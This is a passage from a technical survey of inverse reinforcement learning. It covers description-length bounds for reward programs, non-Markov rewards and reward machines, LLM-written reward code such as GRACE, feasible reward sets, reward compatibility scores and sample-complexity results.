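Suppose a reward takes $b$ bits to write. There are at most $2^b$ rewards of that length. Suppose also that each observation is an independent chance to catch a wrong reward. A reward whose predictions fail in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases then survives $m$ observations with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The probability that any such reward survives is at most $2^b e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which falls to $\delta$ once

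$$m \ge \frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The term $b \ln 2$ is the logarithm of the number of candidates. The learner doesn't know $b$ in advance, so it divides $\delta$ among the possible lengths, giving $\delta/(2b^2)$ to length $b$. These shares add up to less than $\delta$, and the division adds the term $\ln(2b^2)$. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound for programs that label examples. Demonstrations are less tidy than labelled examples, because experts make mistakes and the steps of a trip depend on each other, but the size of the class still enters through its logarithm.

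One can also state the bound in terms of a prior over rewards, which must be fixed before seeing the data. A reward with prior probability $P(r)$ contributes a term $-\ln P(r)$, and giving a $b$-bit program a prior of $2^{-b}$ yields the same $b \ln 2$ as before.

A small language made for the courier could have 32 symbols for the numbers from −5 to 5, the properties of a state, arithmetic and an end mark. Each symbol takes 5 bits. The rule uses five symbols and the end mark, so $b = 30$ and $b\ln 2 = 20.8$, compared with 14.4 for the six-weight class and 480 for the free table. Doubling the vocabulary to add the time of day, the weather and thirty other properties raises $b\ln 2$ only to 25. Writing the same rule in Python, at 7 bits a character, gives 136. The designer still chooses features by picking the vocabulary, but an unnecessary feature now adds little to $b\ln 2$.

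The free table has about $2^{692}$ possible settings, and there are fewer than $2^{100}$ programs shorter than 100 bits, so almost no table has a short program. Preferring short programs therefore assumes that what people want is regular. This assumption can be wrong, since Google's route model gained most from corrections to individual links. Length also can't always decide between rules that fit the same behavior. For the courier who only carries parcels in the morning, `-3 * grass * morning` fits as well as the true rule and is exactly as long.

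The other difficulty is the search. At the speed assumed earlier for the courier's grid, planning for every 30-bit program would take about nine months. Singhal and colleagues calculate that even ten characters of ordinary text allow $1.2\times10^{21}$ strings. Gradients don't help, because a multiplication sign can't be changed into a plus sign in small steps.

### Rewards that depend on history

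Programs can also make the reward depend on past states and actions. Every reward so far has been Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, a 2017 paper, describes a robot that must reach a recharging tile without touching lava and, if it steps in water, must cross a drying tile before it recharges. A reward based only on the current tile would be the same whether the robot reached the recharging tile wet or dry.

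*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an even simpler example. An agent moves between two states and has the same two actions in each. The designer wants it to use a different action in each state but doesn't care which action it uses where, so two policies are acceptable and two aren't. A policy is optimal only if it takes a best action in every state it visits. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions must be best in both states, which makes the two unacceptable policies optimal as well. So no Markov reward can make only the acceptable policies optimal. For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

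Such tasks aren't rare. The paper's experiments used randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward. Other tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the given states. If the state includes the agent's last move, a reward for repeating it is easy to write. The courier's parcel flag is a memory of this kind, supplied by the designer. When the designer doesn't know what the expert is keeping track of, the learner has to infer what to remember as well as the reward.

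Another fix is to use several Markov rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-state problem by counting the discounted uses of one action and requiring the total to be at least 2 and at most 8. The two unacceptable policies, always using that action and never using it, give totals of 10 and 0, so both fail. Miura proves that enough limits like these can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one.

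Formal task descriptions have memory built in. A finite automaton has a fixed number of memory states and moves between them according to what it observes. The robot's automaton needs two states, "dry" and "wet", and switches between them when the robot reaches water or a drying tile. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward at each step. Temporal logic expresses rules about sequences with operators such as "always", "at some time" and "since". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines and linear temporal logic can both rank policies that mix two actions above policies that repeat one, in a case where Markov rewards can't. But it also gives an ordering that Markov rewards can express and linear temporal logic can't, so switching to linear temporal logic loses some orderings too.

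### Inferring the rule from demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, treat a task as a set of acceptable paths, with reward 1 for a path in the set and 0 for any other. Let $p$ be the share of the $n$ demonstrations that satisfy a rule and $q$ the probability that random actions would satisfy it. Their maximum-entropy argument leads to the score

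$$n\Big[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big],$$

and they exclude rules with $p < q$, on the assumption that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. If every demonstration satisfies the rule, the score is $n\ln(1/q)$. Five demonstrations then give a score of 3.5 to a rule that random actions satisfy half the time, and 23 to one they satisfy once in a hundred. A rule that allows everything has $q=1$ and scores zero, so the trivial explanation that troubled Ng and Russell comes last.

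A rule can now win by being too narrow. One that permits only the five recorded paths has a tiny $q$ and beats every sensible rule. The only way to prevent this is to leave such rules off the list of candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues built their list from a small grammar of temporal-logic formulas over the four tile colours, which generated 930 candidates.

They also used the logical relations between candidates. If one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule has the lower $q$ and scores at least as well, so the learner doesn't need to compute $q$ for the looser one. The search computed $q$ for 172 of the 930 rules and took about 95 seconds. From five demonstrations, it found exactly the rule against recharging while wet.

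The robot already had the rule "recharge and avoid lava", and it could combine this rule with the new one using a logical "and". Numerical rewards are less safe to combine because the behaviour depends on their relative sizes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fitted a maximum-entropy reward to the lava task alone. It worked on the original grid, but after they removed one recharging tile, the best route under the same reward went through the lava. However, yes-or-no rules can't directly express a preference like "as fast as possible".

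In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) switched to the causal-entropy model of the expert. They encoded the environment compactly, which reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the episode length.

### Putting a price on memory

A list of 930 formulas is hardly a vast class. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, search all finite automata over the tile colours and use description length to keep the answer simple. They minimise

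$$\text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi),$$

where $\text{size}(\varphi)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton and $h(\varphi)$ is minus the log-probability of the demonstrations under it. An extra memory state is worth having only if it makes the behaviour sufficiently less surprising. This rules out the automaton that memorises five paths, unless those paths are hard to explain in any other way.

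Instead of trying automata one by one, the search uses the parts of the demonstrations that are surprising under the current guess. Suppose that guess is "recharge and avoid lava", and the robot slips into water, then detours to a drying tile. Under this guess, the robot should probably have gone straight to the recharging tile. The search therefore tentatively treats the direct path as a failure, labels it as a negative example, and looks for small automata that agree with all the labels so far. The smallest ones now need a state for "wet".

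Given one unfinished demonstration and the lava and recharging rules, the method found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. It also learned the whole task from two demonstrations, with the score dropping sharply at about the fifteenth round. Listing automata in order of size did much worse in both tests. But the experimenters helped the search by deleting blank tiles from the example paths and merging repeated colours. The learned automata also differed from the true one on sequences that the robot had little chance to show on this grid within the 15-step planning horizon, just as demonstrations on a map without lava can't show that the robot avoids it.

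*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers reward machines with numerical rewards. Its prior gives each transition a 3/4 chance of having zero reward and a 3/5 chance of leaving the memory unchanged. The negative logarithm of this prior is a description length. With three memory states and two possible rewards, a transition with no reward and no memory change takes 1.2 bits, while one that changes the memory and gives a reward takes 4.3. Even small problems have millions of candidate machines, too many to compare in pairs as the 2017 method does, so the paper uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as the search continues.

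In a coffee-delivery task, one machine makes weak coffee, worth 1, and another makes strong coffee, worth 2. A learner using the inferred reward averaged 2.0 per episode, while the noisy expert averaged 1.37. However, Topper and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 demonstrations per task and told the learner how many memory states to use. Success with one or two demonstrations in one grid world doesn't show that so few are enough for automata in general.

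Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, show how well a reward machine could be recovered from unlimited data. If a soft-optimal expert's policy in the same state differs after two histories, those histories must have led to different memory states. They turn every such pair into a logical constraint and use a solver to find the smallest machine that satisfies them all. Given the expert's exact policy for all histories up to a certain finite length, this method finds the true machine or one that would produce the same behaviour. They leave open how many demonstrations it takes to estimate that policy well enough.

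### Language models as a source of candidates

All these methods search over a small, hand-chosen vocabulary. A language model trained on code can propose programs in a general-purpose programming language, and most of its proposals at least look sensible. Singhal and colleagues tested this on labelled examples rather than rewards. In their method, a model sees 100 examples and proposes up to five programs, and the method uses another 100 examples to choose which program to keep. GPT-5 found a rule that depends on whether the number of 1s among ten unknown bits, out of a hundred, is even or odd. Transformers trained by gradient descent stayed near chance on this rule even with 100,000 examples. GPT-5 was also at chance when it couldn't run code, so its success didn't come only from good first guesses.

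The guarantee for this procedure doesn't depend on program length. If the model has probability $p$ of proposing a program with error at most $\varepsilon$, about $\ln(2/\delta)/p$ proposals are enough to get one. Choosing among $k$ proposals on $m$ fresh examples adds an error of at most $2\sqrt{\ln(4k/\delta)/(2m)}$. With five proposals, 100 fresh examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the added error is at most 0.35, which is a weak bound. Also, $p$ is unknown and can be tiny for an unfamiliar rule.

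*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward programs for simulated robots from a description of the task and the environment's code. Each run had five rounds, with 16 candidate programs per round. The system trained a policy with each candidate that executed and measured the policy's success at the actual task. GPT-4 then revised the best program using statistics from training. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

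Eureka uses the true task reward to score candidate reward functions, searching for one that is easier to learn from than the true reward. Because it already has the true reward and uses no demonstrations, it doesn't do inverse reinforcement learning. A company that could score a courier's routes directly wouldn't need to infer what the courier wants.

### GRACE

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) learns reward programs without using the true reward, starting from expert demonstrations and some trajectories from a random policy. A language model reads a sample of the demonstrations and writes a first set of Python reward functions, which an evolutionary search then improves. In each round, the search picks programs with probability proportional to the exponential of their fitness. For each program picked, it shows the language model the code, some states that the program scores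 incorrectly and the rewards it gives them, and asks for a corrected version. The best programs, old and new, go on to the next round.

The fitness of a program $r$ comes from adversarial IRL:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}[\log(1-D_r)], \qquad D_r = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a|s)}.$$

As in GAIL, a good score means that $D_r$ separates the expert's states from others. Scoring a program this way requires no planning, so it is practical to score thousands of candidates. But a reward can separate the recorded states perfectly and still guide an agent poorly when it is trying to reach them. Where that happened, Sapora and colleagues asked the language model to reshape the reward so that it rises steadily along the expert's path.

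The method can also train a policy on the best program so far, add that policy's trajectories to the negative examples and resume the search. This exposes rewards that an agent can exploit without behaving like the expert. Sapora and colleagues added trajectories this way ten times in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with walking robots. In their other two test environments, the search used only the initial trajectories.

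One of those was BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent carries out instructions such as opening a door of a given colour. GRACE had 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL had 2,000. The table gives success rates for agents trained on each method's reward and for an agent trained on the true reward.

| BabyAI task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks, one reward function | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
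| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents trained on GRACE's rewards can outperform agents trained on the true reward, because the true reward comes only on success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress. With only 8 trajectories, GAIL almost never succeeded on most tasks.

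The results were closer in MuJoCo. Using the better of two language models for each robot, GRACE scored slightly higher than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on three of the four robots, but by no more than about the variation between runs. On the fourth, Humanoid, which has the most complicated state, GRACE scored 5,921 and GAIL 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. The search took about 2,000 model calls per task.

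### What the comparison with GAIL measures

The ratio of 8 to 2,000 overstates the advantage of writing rewards as code. In BabyAI, GRACE's programs read an array that gives the type and colour of the object in every cell. The GAIL baseline fine-tuned a vision-language model on pictures of the grid, so it had to learn to recognise a red ball before it could learn that one is the goal. A fairer baseline would be a small network that reads the same array. In MuJoCo, where the task doesn't involve recognising objects in pictures, most of GRACE's lead disappears.

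Both methods also had a lot of help in BabyAI. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, and Sapora and colleagues used only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, which is close to labelling the goal. The multi-task reward function receives the instruction in words, so the demonstrations don't have to convey the whole task.

The description-length bound doesn't explain why GRACE needs so few demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues print a 220-line program for the task of setting a timer on an Android phone. At only 20 characters a line and 7 bits a character, its description length is 30,800 bits, or about 21,000 nats, more than forty times that of the courier's free table. The fitness function doesn't penalise length either. If eight trajectories are enough, it's because the language model already gives the right sort of program a high probability before it sees any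 demonstrations. Nobody has measured that probability, but in principle one could compute it for the final program.

That probability needn't follow program length. Singhal and colleagues had GPT-5 learn to recognise 100-digit primes from examples, and it reached 100 percent accuracy. When the label depended instead on whether the number plus 47 was prime, accuracy fell to 81 percent, though the program is only a few characters longer. Familiarity seems to matter more than simplicity. Results on the three new BabyAI levels, which Sapora and colleagues made because the language model may have seen the public ones in training, also suggest this. On OpenMatchingDoor, the only new level where the true reward trained a competent agent, GRACE did less than half as well. One level is weak evidence, and the two language models are far behind those of late 2026, but new levels are the most relevant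 test for a reward that nobody has written down before.

The main advantage of code may be that people can check it. In the printed reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, a comment describes a bonus when either of two features is negative, but the code applies a penalty. It adds twice the negative value and then subtracts half its absolute value, so a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5. The search kept this program despite the mismatch because it separated the recorded states well enough. A reader can find the mistake in a minute, which would be hopeless in a neural network, but the program still doesn't explain why those features should be near zero for a hopping robot.

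Other failures occur because the examples leave out necessary information. On a task that involves opening two doors in a given order, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order. Its programs can store information during an episode, so the class included rewards that check the order, but both doors are open in the final state whichever the agent opened first. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative trajectory easily fixes this, though whoever supplies it must already know that the order matters.

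## Keeping every reward consistent with the behaviour

GRACE could return a reward that ignored the order of the doors because its examples fitted that reward just as well as one that checked the order. Every method so far breaks such ties somehow, for example by choosing the widest margin, the greatest entropy, the shortest program or a language model's first guess. The choice may be sensible, but a user who reads the reward can't tell which parts came from the demonstrations and which from the tie-break.

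The alternative is to describe every reward that fits the expert's behaviour. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) argue in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that this is the only sensible goal, since the zero reward fits every optimal expert.

### The feasible reward set

Ng and Russell's cone already described all the state rewards under which a given policy is optimal. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, made the whole set the thing to learn and asked how many samples that takes. Write $V^{\pi_E}(s)$ for the expert's expected return from state $s$, and $Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ once and following the expert afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage of the action. The expert is optimal when no action has a positive advantage, so the feasible reward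 set is

$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{\, r : Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) - V^{\pi_E}(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a \,\big\}.$$

There is also an explicit formula for its members. Choose any value $V(s)$ for each state and any loss $\ell(s,a) \ge 0$ for each action that the expert never takes there. For the expert's own actions, set $\ell(s,a) = 0$. Then

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - \ell(s,a)$$

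is feasible, and every feasible reward has this form. Moving the sum to the left-hand side shows why: each of the expert's actions is worth exactly $V(s)$, and each of the others is worth $V(s) - \ell(s,a)$. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

The formula depends on which actions the expert takes, but not on how often. An optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions, so the frequencies carry no information about the reward. If the courier always makes the same move in a given state, there are 200 values and 600 losses to choose, as many free numbers as the table has entries. Knowing an optimal courier's policy exactly therefore imposes inequalities on the table but removes none of its 800 dimensions. A soft-optimal courier's exact probabilities are more informative in this sense,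 because they leave only 200 dimensions open.

### What it costs to learn the set

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples it takes to estimate the feasible set. Their learner can pick any state, action and time step and observe a random next state. An estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if every reward in either the true set or the estimated set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ at every entry. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.

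From here on, let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions and $H$ the number of steps in the task. Metelli and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that achieves accuracy $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, there is an environment in which the expected number of samples is at least

$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac12\log\frac1\delta + \frac{S}{5}\Big).$$

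This holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$ and the constant doubles.

The $S$ inside the brackets makes the total grow with the square of the number of states. In the environment used to derive this term, the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability, while every other action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less. For any given half, some reward in the set puts high values on those states, so the learner must identify the whole pattern for every action. The 2021 paper needed a number of samples proportional to $SA$, but it compared the sets only at chosen reference rewards. The extra factor of $S$ comes from requiring accuracy for all rewards at once.

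Metelli and colleagues show that the number of samples a simple strategy needs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The strategy takes one sample for every combination of state, action and step, updates its error bounds, and repeats until all of the bounds are below $\varepsilon$.

The lower bound and the guarantee for the simple strategy agree in their rates of growth, but their values are far apart. For an environment of the courier's size, with 30 steps, fixed transition probabilities, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the lower bound is about 6 million samples and the guarantee is about 1.4 trillion. Both figures are for the hardest environments. From each state, each of the courier's moves always has the same outcome, so a learner who knew that could learn the map from 800 samples. Zhao and colleagues object that these results need a simulator in which the learner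 can jump to any state, and they give efficient algorithms for recorded data and for ordinary exploration.

Restricting the reward class can make the set of rewards consistent with the behaviour harder to estimate. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the expert picks an action that leads to state X with probability 0.501 and to Y otherwise. The alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert is optimal if X is worth at least as much as Y. A learner who estimates the first probability as 0.499 concludes that Y is worth at least as much as X, and the estimated set is then a full unit from the true one. More data shrinks the estimation error, but the gap between the sets stays the same while the estimate is below 0.5. If rewards can also depend on the action, changing one action's reward by 0.002 corrects the mistake. Metelli and colleagues give examples of this kind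 for state-only rewards, rewards that can't change over time, and rewards that must separate the expert's action from the rest by a margin.

### One weight, and a query for every state

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove a more damaging result about small classes. They consider linear MDPs, in which the reward and the probability of reaching each next state are both weighted sums of $d$ known features. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this structure lets an algorithm find a good policy from a number of samples that depends on $d$ and not on the number of states. They show that learning the feasible set can still require a number of samples that grows with the number of states.

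Their counterexample is a one-step problem with $S$ possible starting states and two actions. The only feature is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so the reward in every state is $\theta$ for action 1 and 0 for action 2, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

An expert who takes action 1 everywhere is optimal for any $\theta$ from 0 to 1. If the expert instead takes action 2 in one state, that state requires $\theta \le 0$ while the others still require $\theta \ge 0$, so only $\theta = 0$ remains. A learner who has asked about all the states but one, and has seen action 1 every time, can't tell whether the set of possible $\theta$ is the whole interval from 0 to 1 or the single point 0. These two sets are a distance of 1 apart, so no estimate can be within less than one half of both. To guarantee an error below one half, the learner has to query the expert in all $S$ states.

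The class has one parameter, fewer than any of the courier's classes, and a one-step task has no transitions to learn. The difficulty comes from the definition of the target. A reward belongs to the feasible set only if it makes the expert optimal in every state, so a single state where the expert is suboptimal can remove almost all the members. The same bound holds when the expert's suboptimality is within a known range.

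The hard case is unusual, though, because an expert who makes the exception is optimal only for $\theta = 0$, which means not caring which action is taken. If a real person took action 1 in 999 states out of 1,000, most observers would conclude that the person preferred action 1 and had made one mistake. An estimate that missed the exception would arguably be more useful.

### Reward compatibility

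Lazzati and colleagues accordingly replace the yes-or-no condition with a score, the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible return under a candidate reward:

$$C(r) = \max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E),$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. This is the quantity that the linear methods minimised over their weights, before they added anything to exclude the zero reward. A score of zero means that the reward is feasible, and a higher score means a worse fit.

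In their example, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 0 for the muffin and is otherwise the same. Neither is feasible, because both make the cake the best choice. But the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, which reflects how much worse the second explains the expert's choice. Swapping the values of cake and soup in the first candidate leaves its score at 0.01, which is reasonable because the expert's choice gives no information about how the two rejected foods compare.

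In the one-step task, the exception now has little effect on the score. If the $S$ starting states are equally likely, an expert who always takes action 1 scores 0 for any positive $\theta$, and an expert who makes one exception scores $\theta/S$, which is 0.001 with 1,000 states and $\theta = 1$. A learner who never sees a rare state makes an error of at most $\theta$ times the probability of starting there.

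However, the score depends on the scale of the reward. A reward of 0 for the muffin, 0.01 for the cake and 0 for the soup also has a score of 0.01, though it ranks the foods as the bad candidate does. Dividing the expert's return by the best possible return removes the dependence on scale, but adding a constant to every reward then changes the ratio. A threshold on the score is meaningful only after the user has fixed a scale.

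### Testing a proposed reward

To turn the score into an algorithm, Lazzati and colleagues treat IRL as classification. The user proposes a reward and a threshold, and the algorithm answers whether the score is below the threshold. Their method, CATY-IRL (from "compatibility"),

1. explores the environment with no particular reward in mind, to estimate the transitions well enough to plan for any reward,
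2. averages the proposed reward's return over the expert's recorded trajectories,
3. plans for the proposed reward in the estimated environment to find the best possible return, and
4. subtracts the expert's return from the best return and compares the result with the threshold.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, so the algorithm can misclassify only rewards whose true score is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. A user who mainly wants to avoid accepting bad rewards can lower the threshold by $\varepsilon$.

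Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the exploration step needs at most this many episodes:

| Environment | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|
| Tabular (finitely many states, no assumed structure) | $\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\big(S+\log\frac1\delta\big)$ |
| Linear MDP with $d$ features | $\frac{H^5d}{\varepsilon^2}\big(d+\log\frac1\delta\big)$ |

These counts cover only the samples used to learn the environment's transitions, not the expert's demonstrations. In the tabular case, the count depends on the number of states in the same way as for the feasible set, so using the score doesn't reduce the samples needed by a user who wants to test every possible reward. For a short list of proposed rewards, the bracketed term shrinks to roughly the length of the list. In linear MDPs, the count doesn't depend on the number of states, which the impossibility theorem rules out for the feasible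 set.

A linear MDP is a much stronger assumption than a linear reward. It requires any two steps with the same features to lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The courier's six features for surface and parcel violate this, because steps on two different roads can have the same features but lead to different places. When only the reward is linear, the exploration count stays at the tabular rate.

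Exploration may also be impossible, for instance where it would be dangerous. Suppose nobody has recorded what happens when the courier turns into a certain alley. A reward for speed makes the usual route a poor choice if the alley is a shortcut, but possibly the best choice if it's a dead end. More recordings of the usual route will never determine the score. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute a best and a worst score over all the ways the unseen parts of the environment could behave. They don't test either version of the method experimentally.

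### Several imperfect demonstrators

Conditions on a set are easy to combine, because one can simply keep the rewards that satisfy all of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this to learn from a group in which nobody is optimal. For each demonstrator $k$, the user declares the largest amount $\varepsilon_k$ by which that person might fall short of the best possible return. A candidate reward $r$ survives if

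$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \quad\text{for every } k.$$

Adding an unknown value for each state makes these conditions linear, so a linear program can search the rewards that satisfy them. Another demonstrator can shrink this set of rewards but not enlarge it, and the true reward stays in the set if the declared bound is correct.

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the surviving rewards agree closely with the behaviour of an unobserved optimal expert. The first is that some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to the optimal expert's, and the declared bounds on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal are small. The second is that, under every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator would fall short by more than the declared bound. This can hold even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, but the bounds must be tight,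 because loose bounds allow wrong rewards to survive.

The test of the second condition used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one portal and walked past the rest. The table shows how far the optimal policy's return falls below the best possible return, both measured under the learned reward, so lower is better. It also includes a test in which each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal.

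| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows a different portal | Intersected sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one portal more | Intersected sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one portal more | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy fits the pooled data, in which 19 of 20 people ignore any given portal, so it learns that portals aren't worth using. A similar test used a small language model and five arithmetic tools, and each demonstrator could use one tool. With all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred a correct response to a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32 percent, below the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

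The weak point is the declared bounds, because a user who knows how far each person falls short of the optimum already knows a lot about the reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds using validation performance, but that requires an independent way to recognise good performance. The set of remaining rewards also includes the constant reward. To choose one reward from the set, they maximise the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy that the user believes to be worse, which is sensible but only a tie-break.

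### How an agent can act on a set

An obvious objection to keeping every reward is that an agent needs a policy. The feasible set is infinite, so no program can list all its members, and different members can lead to different policies. Skalse and Abate prove for a wide class of behavioural models that a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities may have different optimal policies from the true reward when those probabilities change.

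Picking an arbitrary member of the feasible set is unsafe even in the original environment, because a feasible reward can make other policies optimal alongside the expert's, and these may perform terribly under the true reward. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can return one reward guaranteed to give every policy roughly its true return, even with complete knowledge of the environment and the expert. For example, a policy that visits only states the expert never visits earns 0 under one feasible reward and $H$, the maximum, under another, so any single estimate of its return may be wrong by $H/2$. This is consistent with earlier guarantees for the feasible set, which ensure an accurate reward for each choice of the values and losses in the explicit formula but don't identify the true choice.

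Keeping every reward consistent with the behaviour exposes an ambiguity that exists whatever the method and that returning a single reward conceals, but it doesn't help the agent choose how to act. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes three ways to proceed. The optimistic approach, which most IRL algorithms take, is to pick one reward from the set and hope it is right. The cautious approach is to minimise the agent's worst shortfall over the set, but this is generally hard to compute, can be too conservative, and needs an arbitrary limit on the size of the rewards. The third approach is to minimise the average shortfall. Because return is linear in the reward, this amounts to planning for the average reward, or centroid, of the set.

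An average requires a prior. Giving equal weight to every table with entries between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. They change the limits on the rewards so that every deterministic policy is equally likely, and the centroid then has a very simple form. Apart from scale, it is

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert takes } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ but doesn't take } a,\\ 1/A & \text{if the expert never visits } s.\end{cases}$$

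In the explicit formula, the values $V(s)$ are positive as often as negative and average out to zero, while the losses average out to the same constant for every action the expert avoids. The centroid therefore depends only on whether the expert took the action. For a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state, the centroid is $\log\pi_E(a|s)$, a trivial reward that only encodes what the expert does.

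The centroid can be learned from few trips. If an optimal expert visits 30 states, each on at least a tenth of trips, 64 trips are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95 percent confidence. Planning with it in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. In a new environment, it mostly leads the agent to repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a grid where they reversed the effect of the arrow moves, and the resulting policies closely resembled those designed to copy the expert's state-action frequencies. If the city turns a road on the courier's route into a lawn, the centroid still rewards the old move across it, with or without a parcel, because averaging over all possible reward tables removes any connection between one patch of grass and another.

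A set of consistent rewards is more useful when the reward class has some structure. Suppose the courier's reward has the same six weights, with each road cell fixed at −1 and each grass cell between −5 and 0. With a parcel, the courier takes three cells of road to avoid one cell of grass, and without a parcel the courier crosses the grass. The weights that fit this behaviour are −5 to −3 for grass with a parcel and −3 to 0 for grass without one. On a new map where the way round is only two cells long, going round with a parcel is best under all of these rewards, so the agent can act without choosing between them. Accepting rewards with a compatibility score of up to 0.5 would extend the range for grass with a parcel only to −2.5, and going round would still be best.

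If the path around the grass is four cells long, some of the rewards favour it and others favour crossing the grass, so the agent has a reason to ask for another demonstration. The free table leaves unvisited cells unconstrained, so the rewards that fit the behaviour would favour different routes on both maps, and the agent would have to ask every time.

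## How many demonstrations a larger class of rewards needs

How fast the number of demonstrations grows with the size of the reward class depends on what the learner has to achieve. If it only has to match the expert's return under every candidate reward, the number it needs grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. Even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough to identify the true reward.

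### Counting the candidates

Scale the rewards so that every demonstration has a return between 0 and 1 under every candidate. For one fixed candidate $r$, let $\hat J_r$ be the average return of $n$ independent demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded, independent quantities is likely to stray from its expectation. Here it gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat J_r - J_r(\pi_E)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

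The learner needs accurate estimates for all the candidates at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ that sum is $2|\mathcal{R}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, which is at most $\delta$ when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The logarithm appears because the same demonstrations serve for every candidate.

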